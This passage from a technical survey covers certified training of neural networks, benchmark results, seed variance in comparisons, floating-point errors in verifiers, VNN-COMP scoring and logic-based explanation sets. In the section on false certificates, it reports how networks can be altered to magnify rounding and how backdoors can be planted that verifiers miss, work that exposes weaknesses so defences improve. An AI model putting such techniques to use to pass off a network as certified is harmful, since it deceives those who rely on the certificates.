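The most successful recent methods combine an attack with interval bounds:

- **SABR**, which Mark Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes intervals over a small box inside the ball instead of the whole ball. It places the box around the point an attack found, moving it inwards if it would stick out.
- **MTL-IBP** computes the attack loss and the interval loss separately and takes a weighted average, with weight α on the interval loss.
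- **CC-IBP** averages the two margins first and then computes one loss from the result.

The table shows what these methods compute for the original example at ε = 0.7, with α = 0.1 and a small box one tenth as wide as the ball.

| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Attack | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| CC-IBP | 0 | 0.69 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.1 and −0.9, averaged after computing the losses | 0.70 |
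| SABR | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Intervals | −0.9 | 1.24 |

De Palma and colleagues, who introduced MTL-IBP and CC-IBP in 2024, call such losses expressive. An expressive loss has a setting that moves it continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss, and the loss never falls as the weight on the intervals rises. These losses generally no longer guarantee an upper bound on the robust loss, but the certificates are still sound because a verifier checks the finished network over the whole ball.

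The best interval weight depends on the radius. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP used a weight of 0.004 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. CC-Dist, De Palma's method, trains the new network to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to give the teacher's class probabilities even on attacked images, and adds the interval loss separately. An ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while a teacher that gives two classes 90% and 10% sets a target margin of log 9, about 2.2.

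The two papers report conflicting results on which kind of teaching works better. De Palma found that a version based on class scores had lower ordinary and certified accuracy than CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues compared CC-Dist with AD-CERT, which also uses class scores, using the same teachers for both. CC-Dist's ordinary accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher, but its certified accuracy was 3.5 points lower. The two score-based methods differed, since De Palma's also passed the interval bounds through the comparison with the teacher. Melis and colleagues also reused AD-CERT's settings for CC-Dist and acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap.

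### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The single-unit network is easy to certify because it ignores x1, but this also limits what it can represent. At (0.2, −0.8), the original network returns class A and the simpler one returns class B. If A is correct, the simpler network has tighter intervals but misclassifies this point. Interval training can similarly make large networks less accurate as it tightens their intervals. Too much of it can reduce certified accuracy as well, because certified accuracy counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly.

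Melis and colleagues lowered the interval weight on TinyImageNet from 0.05 to 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the intervals had too little influence.

The AD-CERT networks had lower ordinary accuracy than their teachers. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.9%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 88.7% to 79.2% at a radius of 2/255, and from 73.6% to 53.7% at 8/255. The teachers had already lost some ordinary accuracy from being trained to resist attacks, so these figures understate the total loss.

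At the larger radius, 8/255, the AD-CERT network classified 36.7% of images correctly under attack, and the verifier certified 35.8%, leaving 0.9% undecided. A better verifier could therefore raise certified accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and any larger gain would require a different network. At 2/255, 3.3% of images were undecided.

### Current L_∞ results

The table gives results from papers published in 2026. All of them use CNN7, a network with five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The figures for CC-Dist are averages over six training runs.

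| Dataset | Radius | Method and source | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 99.25% | 98.53% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 98.85% | 93.98% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Intervals only, Kaulen and colleagues | 98.52% | 94.00% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
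| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CC-Dist, De Palma | 81.59% | 64.43% | OVAL | 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR, Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% | 64.11% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Intervals only, Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% | 55.99% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CC-Dist, De Palma | 55.18% | 35.05% | OVAL | 2026 |
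| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Intervals only, Kaulen and colleagues | 50.98% | 35.35% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 28.19% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CC-Dist, De Palma | 43.86% | 27.61% | OVAL | 2026 |

SortNet, an older and different kind of network whose layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, is still ahead at 8/255. It certifies 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius, with an ordinary accuracy of 54.8%. It falls well behind at the smaller radii, certifying 56.9% of images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

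### Are the published comparisons fair?

Every method in the table has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues object that papers usually report results for only one setting per method, often without explaining the choice, which can affect the ranking. They propose comparing each method's Pareto front, the set of results where no other setting raises one accuracy without lowering the other.

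These fronts come from automated searches, one for each of four training methods: intervals alone, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. Each search tried 300 combinations of settings per benchmark, including the learning rate, training radius, attack strength and speed of the build-up. Fast incomplete verifiers scored the candidates, and α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best, with up to 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

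The older methods did much better than their published results. CROWN-IBP's original paper reported 71.5% ordinary and 54.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, and the search found a setting that reached 76.8% and 59.9%. MTL-IBP gained about three points of certified accuracy on TinyImageNet over the best earlier result. No method was best in every case, but at the small radii, SABR generally did best when ordinary accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did.

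At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the four methods performed almost equally. Intervals alone had already certified 35.0% in 2021, and none of the newer ReLU methods in the table has improved on that by a full percentage point. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

Kaulen and colleagues also criticize the common practice of choosing settings on the same test images later used to measure accuracy, which makes the published figures too optimistic. When they chose settings on separate images, the resulting fronts were worse in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. Their figures in the table still come from settings chosen on the test images, for comparability with earlier work. De Palma also chose settings on the evaluation images.

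The search trains each setting only once, so a setting can reach the front through a lucky run. Retraining the selected settings with three random seeds gave standard deviations of at most 0.5 percentage points, so Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of up to 0.5 points. AD-CERT's lead over plain intervals at 8/255 is within that range.

Fair comparisons also take a long time. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Reducing the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 cut this to 208 hours and left the front almost unchanged.

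### How much depends on the random seed

Le and Cao reach a more alarming conclusion about published comparisons. They trained small four-layer ResNets with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Besides MNIST, they used pictures of the Martian surface from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the network had to classify by whether frost was present. They shrank these to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, stopped training at 84% accuracy, and again compared ten seeds on 100 images with α,β-CROWN.

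| Dataset | L_∞ radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Ordinary accuracy varied by only 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.2 on the Mars pictures. Le and Cao also collected the largest improvement reported in each of eleven papers on certified robustness. These improvements ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. The largest spread on each dataset exceeded all of these improvements, so Le and Cao consider the published gains unconvincing.

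That conclusion does not follow for certified training. Most of the eleven papers concern networks trained for certification or classifiers that use randomized smoothing, and Le and Cao tested neither. With certified training, Kaulen and colleagues measured a spread of at most 0.5 points, and De Palma's 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy, over six runs, were no wider than ±0.5. The spread is probably small because certified training directly controls how tight the bounds are, which ordinary training does not. With variation this small, an improvement of five points is far outside the noise, but many recent improvements are not. For example, Melis and colleagues report an average gain of 0.37 points for AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

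The Mars result is also weaker than the MNIST one. With only 100 images, chance alone can produce a spread of up to about five points between networks that are equally certifiable overall. The spread was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii tested, and 11.8 points at the largest.

With ordinary training, one might train ten networks from different seeds and keep the most certifiable. To test whether that choice would hold for other images, Le and Cao split their images into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On the Mars pictures it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. The small sample may partly explain these lower correlations too, but a network chosen on one set of images needs testing on another.

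### The scale reached

The CIFAR-10 version of CNN7 has about 17 million parameters, most of them in one fully connected layer. The hardest L_∞ benchmark in De Palma's study is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes. At a radius of 1/255, CC-Dist classified 28.6% of these images correctly and certified 14.1%. De Palma estimates that verifying one network on the 50,000 test images would take about two weeks.

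Lipschitz networks can be much larger, with up to two billion parameters in LipNeXt by Hu and colleagues, but these results are for the L_2 norm. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not raise it. Larger networks do not always certify more. An earlier Lipschitz network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of TinyImageNet at an L_2 radius of 36/255, while a LipNeXt model with 64 million parameters certified 32.0%.

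Language models now in general use are far larger. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the biggest LipNeXt model. These language models are also transformers, whose standard attention layers have no Lipschitz bound. *Position* (2025), a critique of the security that certificates provide, notes that methods based on interval and linear bounds also worked for only a few kinds of network until very recently.

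## Whether a verifier's answer can be trusted

The usual proofs that a verifier is sound are about an algorithm that computes with real numbers. In practice, the verifier and the network are both programs that round most of the numbers they compute and can have bugs. These problems affect most published certificates. α,β-CROWN, which produced most of the L_∞ results in the previous section, assumes exact real arithmetic for both the network and its own calculations. So do Marabou and several other leading verifiers, as Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

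### How rounding changes an answer

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Float32, a common format for neural networks, keeps about seven decimal digits, and float64 keeps about sixteen. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store.

Suppose the example network runs on a machine that keeps only three digits. In exact arithmetic, the smallest margin in the L_∞ ball of radius 0.749 around (1, 0) is 1.5 − 2 × 0.749 = 0.002, so the network is robust. One point in this ball is (0.997, −0.749), where h1 is 0.248, h2 is 1.746 and the exact margin is 0.002. The machine rounds h2 to 1.75. Its answer then depends on the order in which it evaluates 1.5 + h1 − h2:

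- If it adds h1 first, it gets 1.748 and rounds this to 1.75. Subtracting h2 leaves 0, a tie.
- If it subtracts h2 first, it gets −0.25. Adding h1 leaves −0.002, which is class B.

A certificate for this ball is correct for the mathematical function but false for a program that uses the second order.

More digits make rounding errors smaller but don't rule out large ones. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) give the example of 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20. In float64, working from left to right gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10^20. Subtracting 10^20 before adding 2020 gives the correct answer, 2020. They argue that a verifier should analyse the network as it runs, accounting for rounding and any order of additions.

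### Certificates that turned out to be false

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, the complete verifier based on Tjeng's mixed-integer encoding. They darkened test images until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched the ball around each one for an image that the network classified differently when run. They used 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample in a ball where MIPVerify had proved there were none. A faster convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. This is not an error rate for ordinary images, because the darkened images were at the edge of what the verifier could prove.

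CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. This attack failed because CROWN's bounds were too loose to certify a case so close to the limit. But Jia and Rinard got CROWN to issue a false certificate too, using a network they designed themselves.

A specially designed network can also make the error much larger. Zombori and colleagues built one for which MIPVerify, with all three solvers they tried, reported no counterexample anywhere in the valid input range, although part of that range belonged to the other class. They also added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern triggers, to an MNIST classifier, and the verifier did not detect it. An authority that certifies companies' networks could miss such a backdoor. Tiny random changes to the weights defeat this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that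 others are possible. Murray recounts that in 2025 Attila Szász and colleagues planted backdoors that need no special input. The environment in which the network runs triggers them, for example through its numerical precision or the order of its additions.

Lipschitz certificates usually err on the safe side by underestimating the true radius. However, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that earlier programs for computing them could issue false certificates, partly because the programs often used approximations that can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. Their own certifier computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, but it still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic.

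Murray found false certificates from this certifier as well. When the networks were run normally in float32, false certificates occurred at L_2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual test radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found none. Murray then altered the networks to magnify their rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. At least 204 certificates (2.5%) were false for the altered Fashion-MNIST network, and at least 370 (7.9%) for the altered CIFAR-10 network.

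Rounding therefore seems to be a minor risk for an ordinary network with large margins, but it is a serious one if the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot detect behavior caused by rounding.

### Allowing for rounding in the proof

A verifier can protect its calculations from rounding errors by outward rounding, or rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The computed interval then always contains the exact one. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, uses this method. Without such a safeguard, rounding errors can make a certified radius too large, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* found adversarial examples within such radii.

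The proof must also allow for rounding in the network. On the three-digit machine, computing the example's margin takes four additions or subtractions. For inputs in the ball, every result is below 10 in absolute value, so each operation adds an error of at most 0.005, and the four together add at most 0.02. The program's margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 2ε − 0.02, whatever the order of the last two operations. This certifies every radius below 0.74, compared with 0.75 in exact arithmetic.

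Murray's certifier similarly requires the margin to exceed the Lipschitz constant times ε by more than the largest rounding error possible anywhere in the ball. Increasing the Lipschitz constant instead would not work, because rounding can separate two outputs by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. The certifier can also run the network in float64 to measure its rounding errors and tighten the allowance for them. Murray proved the method correct in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program used in the tests has not been proved correct.

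The table shows how much this lowers certified accuracy for float32 networks. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, also accounts for rounding. It used L_∞ balls small enough to fit inside Murray's L_2 balls.

| Dataset, L_2 radius | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, with rounding | Murray, with measured rounding | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
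| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |

With float64 networks, allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of images either tool certified. With float16, which keeps only about three significant digits, neither tool could certify any images. Murray's certifier rejected all the false certificates found earlier, but it certified nothing for the altered networks at the standard radii.

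An easier approach is to verify a slightly larger radius than needed, for example 0.1 to claim 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this doesn't guarantee the claim is correct, because a network can magnify rounding errors by any amount. They suggest quantized networks instead, whose weights and intermediate values are all multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error, so the verifier and the network compute exactly the same numbers.

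Zero-knowledge certification lets a network's owner prove that a certificate is valid without revealing the weights. In *Azkaban*, Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) found that earlier protocols for this also overlooked rounding errors that could make their certificates false. The problem is worse here because the fixed-point arithmetic in these protocols loses more precision than floating point.

### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP

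VNN-COMP gives the best evidence of how often verifiers are wrong in practice, whether from rounding or from ordinary bugs. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. The organizers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In 2026, a tool called ACT solved 178 of the 186 problems on collision avoidance networks, which would have given it a score of 95.7, but three wrong answers reduced this to 71.5. However, a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero, so a tool can make many mistakes on one benchmark without losing points on others.

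The organizers usually don't know the right answers, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some false proofs may therefore go unnoticed. The counts of incorrect results also include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply a valid one.

One way to test for false proofs is to build problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark starts from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them known to be satisfiable, and turns each into a verification problem, much as in the hardness proofs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and proposes judging tools by such known answers in future.

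In 2025 the organizers also found that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another because of rounding, so they scored the competition twice. Under zero tolerance, a counterexample had to violate the property with no margin for error when they reran it on their own machine, while under small tolerance it could miss by up to 0.000001.

| Tool, 2025 | Score, zero tolerance | Incorrect results | Score, small tolerance | Incorrect results |
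|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 0 | 1600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 5 | 1360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 0 | 1218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

The small tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. Each tool's increase equals the drop in the number of properties it got credit for proving. So all 433 additional errors were proofs that a newly accepted counterexample contradicted, and 382 of them came from SobolBox. Some of those proofs may have been correct for the original problem.

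A tolerance on the input can change a verifier's correct answer. At a radius of 0.7499995, the example network's smallest margin is 0.000001, so no counterexample exists. If the input may lie up to 0.000001 outside the ball, x2 can reach −0.7500005, where the margin is −0.000001 and the network outputs class B. In the competition's terms, the problem changes from unsatisfiable to satisfiable. One tool could therefore prove robustness while another submits a counterexample, and both would be correct under the rules.

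For 2026 the organizers therefore required every counterexample to satisfy the input constraints exactly, and they checked its outputs by running it through the network in a fixed software environment. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample that missed the output constraints by at most 0.0001 still earned full points, but the organizers could not use it to penalize a tool that had proved the property. The reference run also rounds its numbers, so the result for a case very close to the boundary can still depend on the software and hardware.

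| Tool, 2026 | Score | Instances solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
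| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Both tables cover the regular track, which includes other properties besides local robustness. The top three tools of 2026 together had only one known error in almost 9,000 answers. Second place went to Vibecheck, a newcomer that Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe describe as "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by prompting an AI model. Agate, which had by far the most errors, is an early prototype that received no credit for any counterexample. NeuralSAT's 94 errors are harder to dismiss, because it came fourth and had been second the year before. A tool's good overall record therefore does not establish that a particular certificate is correct.

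### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also supply evidence that someone else can check. A counterexample is enough to show that a network is not robust, but to show that it is robust, the verifier has to record why each branch of its search contains no counterexample.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual format, a tree with the same splits as the search. At the end of each branch, the proof gives a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. Take the example network at ε = 0.7, in the branch where x1 − x2 is at least zero. A counterexample there would have to satisfy four constraints:

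1.5 + h1 − h2 ≤ 0, because the margin is not positive

x1 + x2 − h1 ≤ 0, because a ReLU never returns less than its input

h2 − x1 + x2 = 0, because h2 equals its input in this branch

−x2 − 0.7 ≤ 0, because x2 stays in the ball

Adding the first three lines and twice the fourth cancels all the variables and leaves 0.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The multipliers 1, 1, 1 and 2 are the proof for this branch. In the other branch, h2 is 0 and h1 is at least 0, so the first line gives 1.5 ≤ 0, which is also impossible. A checker only has to do these additions, which it can do with exact fractions, and confirm that the two branches cover every case. The verifier can get the multipliers from the linear programs it solves during the search, as *PICID* (2025) explains.

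A program that checks a verifier's proofs is much simpler than the verifier itself, which developers optimize heavily for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that it is therefore enough to prove the checker correct. The verifier Marabou can produce such proofs and includes a checker for them. Researchers have also written a separate checker in Imandra, a language designed for formal reasoning.

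The main obstacle to producing a proof of robustness is the proof's size. It grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, so storing the proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs of robustness, though its organizers name this as a long-term goal. Even a checked proof of this kind covers only the network in real arithmetic, so rounding in the running program must be accounted for separately.

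## How robustness proofs define the inputs a decision depends on

A local robustness proof normally allows every input to vary at once, but a verifier can also hold some inputs at their original values. If it then proves robustness, the fixed inputs are enough to determine the decision within the ball. A counterexample shows that changing only the other inputs can change the decision.

The example network from the first section gives one result of each kind at (1, 0). Holding x2 fixed is enough at every radius, as that section showed. Holding x1 fixed is not enough once the radius is 0.75 or more, because the margin reaches zero at x2 = −0.75. (A margin of zero counts as a change, because the decision holds only while the margin is positive.)

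### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Take an input x₀, a norm and a radius ε. A set S of input features is sufficient when

F(x′) = F(x₀) for every x′ in the ball that agrees with x₀ on S.

This is the definition of local robustness with one extra condition, so a verifier that can hold inputs fixed can check it. A set C is contrastive when some x′ in the ball gets a different class from x₀ and differs from it only on inputs in C. Such an x′ is also a counterexample to local robustness.

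A set is therefore sufficient exactly when the remaining inputs do not form a contrastive set. A sufficient set stays sufficient when inputs are added to it, because fewer inputs are left to vary, and a contrastive set stays contrastive because the old counterexample still works.

The set of all inputs is always sufficient, because fixing every input leaves only x₀, so its sufficiency doesn't show which inputs the decision depends on. The informative sufficient sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any one input is removed. A sufficient set is minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer inputs. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can be much larger than a minimum one. Minimal contrastive sets are defined in the same way.

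### From every possible change to changes within a ball

Program analysis has an older version of this idea, in which a program does not use an input if varying it never changes the result. A related security property, non-interference, rules out any flow of information from a secret input to a public output. *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (2013) surveys a weaker form that only requires a chosen property of the output to stay the same. For instance, if a program's last step multiplies a whole number by 2, the result may depend on a secret input, but it is even whatever the secret input is. Sufficient sets are weaker in the same way, because the scores may change as long as the class doesn't.

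*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives the modern definition for classifiers. It calls minimal sufficient sets prime-implicant explanations, after a term from logic, and lets the freed features take any value. One example classifier decides whether to admit a student, using four yes-or-no features: work experience (W), being a first-time applicant (F), a passed entrance exam (E) and good enough grades (G). A student with all four is admitted, and this decision has three minimal sufficient sets: {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}. Only {W, G} is minimum, but {W, F, E} is still minimal because dropping any of its three features breaks the guarantee.

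The number of minimal sets can grow quickly. Shih and colleagues also studied a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. The prediction for one Republican had 30 minimal sufficient sets, and the smallest contained nine votes.

Their method first converts the classifier into a decision diagram, which can be exponentially large. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided the diagram by using a solver to check whether the fixed values logically imply the prediction. This made the definition usable for small neural networks. They called the sets abductive explanations because abduction means reasoning from an observation to facts that would explain it.

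If freed inputs can take any value, the answer is often useless, because some extreme value of almost any input can change the class. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, therefore limited how far each freed input could move. Their networks classify texts as positive or negative and represent each word as a list of numbers. The numbers for a freed word may vary within a ball around their original values, or within the smallest box that contains the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. The user assigns each word a number called its cost, and an optimal robust explanation is a sufficient set of words with the lowest total cost. If all words have the same cost, it is a minimum sufficient set.

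Even a small radius can be too large to narrow down which words a decision depends on. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest sufficient set at a radius of 0.1 already contained all ten words, so for each word, including "of" and "the", some change to that word alone within that radius changes the classification.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the definition used here, which applies to any L_p ball and any classifier. The earlier unrestricted version is the special case of an L_0 ball whose radius equals the number of inputs, since that ball lets every input take any value.

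These definitions are stricter than those behind popular explanation tools that rely on sampling. Anchors, for example, looks for a set of features that keeps the prediction the same with high probability when the others vary at random, whereas a sufficient set guarantees the same prediction. La Malfa and colleagues found that the sets Anchors returned for their networks were often not sufficient.

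### An example with two inputs

A classifier with margin x1 + x2 − 0.5 has a margin of 1.5 at (1, 1). In the L_∞ ball of radius ε around that point, each input that is free to vary can lower the margin by up to ε, so the smallest margin is 1.5 − ε with one input free and 1.5 − 2ε with both free.

| Radius | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.75 | none | the empty set |
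| from 0.75 to just under 1.5 | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |
| 1.5 and above | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} |

At a radius of 1, lowering either x1 or x2 alone to 0 leaves a margin of 0.5, but lowering both gives a margin of −0.5, which changes the class. It is therefore safe to free either input, but not both. Boumazouza and colleagues describe such features as "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical", and warn that a program must not free several inputs at once just because each passed its own test.

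The middle row also shows that a decision can have more than one minimal sufficient set. At a radius of 1, {x1} and {x2} each qualify, and a program that reports only one of them makes the other input look unimportant.

The minimal sufficient set also depends on the norm. In the L_1 ball, the two inputs share one perturbation budget, so freeing both lowers the margin by no more than freeing one. The set therefore goes straight from empty to {x1, x2} at a radius of 1.5. In the L_2 ball, there is a middle range of radii where fixing one input is enough, but it only starts at about 1.06.

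The same calculation works for any linear classifier. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) calls the score at the original input the slack and uses it to determine how freely the features can vary. In an L_∞ ball, freeing an input can lower the score by at most ε times the absolute value of its weight. A group of inputs is safe to free if these amounts add up to less than the slack. Freeing inputs in order, starting with the smallest absolute weight and stopping before the total reaches the slack, leaves a minimum sufficient set of fixed inputs. Neural networks have no such shortcut, because the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others.

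### Each kind of set determines the other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved this duality for unrestricted changes. They built on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. There, each conflict is a group of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict. Huang and Marques-Silva extended the result to L_p balls.

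The proof has two main steps.

Every sufficient set shares at least one member with every contrastive set. Let S be a sufficient set and C a contrastive set. Because C is contrastive, some point in the ball differs from x₀ only on C and gets a different class. If S and C had no member in common, that point would agree with x₀ on all of S, so S would not be sufficient.

Second, every set H that hits all the contrastive sets is sufficient. If it were not, some point in the ball would agree with x₀ on H and get a different class. The inputs outside H would then form a contrastive set that H does not hit, contradicting the assumption.

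The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive sets. Every contrastive set contains a minimal one, so hitting the minimal ones is enough, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets. In the reverse direction, a set that hits every sufficient set must be contrastive, because otherwise the inputs outside it would form a sufficient set that it doesn't hit. The rest of the argument is the same. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves this reverse step and the second step above as two lemmas, for a related problem. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the ball, so the duality holds for any region that contains x₀.

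The admissions example confirms it. The student with all four features would be rejected after losing W and F, W and E, W and G, F and G, or E and G, but would still be admitted after losing F and E or any single feature. Any set that hits all five pairs must contain W or else all of F, E and G. If it contains W, it must also hit {F, G} and {E, G}, which takes either G or both F and E. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}, the same three sets as before.

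The duality can also expose mistakes. The running example in the 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues predicts whether a user will read an item in a discussion. The user skips long items and reads short ones, except for short follow-ups by unknown authors. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, the paper gives {length, thread} as the only minimal sufficient set, but {length, author} is another. If {length, thread} were the only one, the duality would make {thread} a contrastive set. Changing the thread alone doesn't change the prediction, however, because the user still reads short follow-ups by known authors. The minimal contrastive sets are {length} and {thread, author}, and the duality holds between these and the two sufficient sets.

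A minimum sufficient set is a smallest hitting set of the contrastive sets. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing it from the contrastive sets is often faster than searching for it directly, even though the hitting-set problem is NP-hard.

### Relevant and necessary inputs

The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) calls an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and necessary if it belongs to all of them. In the admissions example, all four features are relevant and none is necessary.

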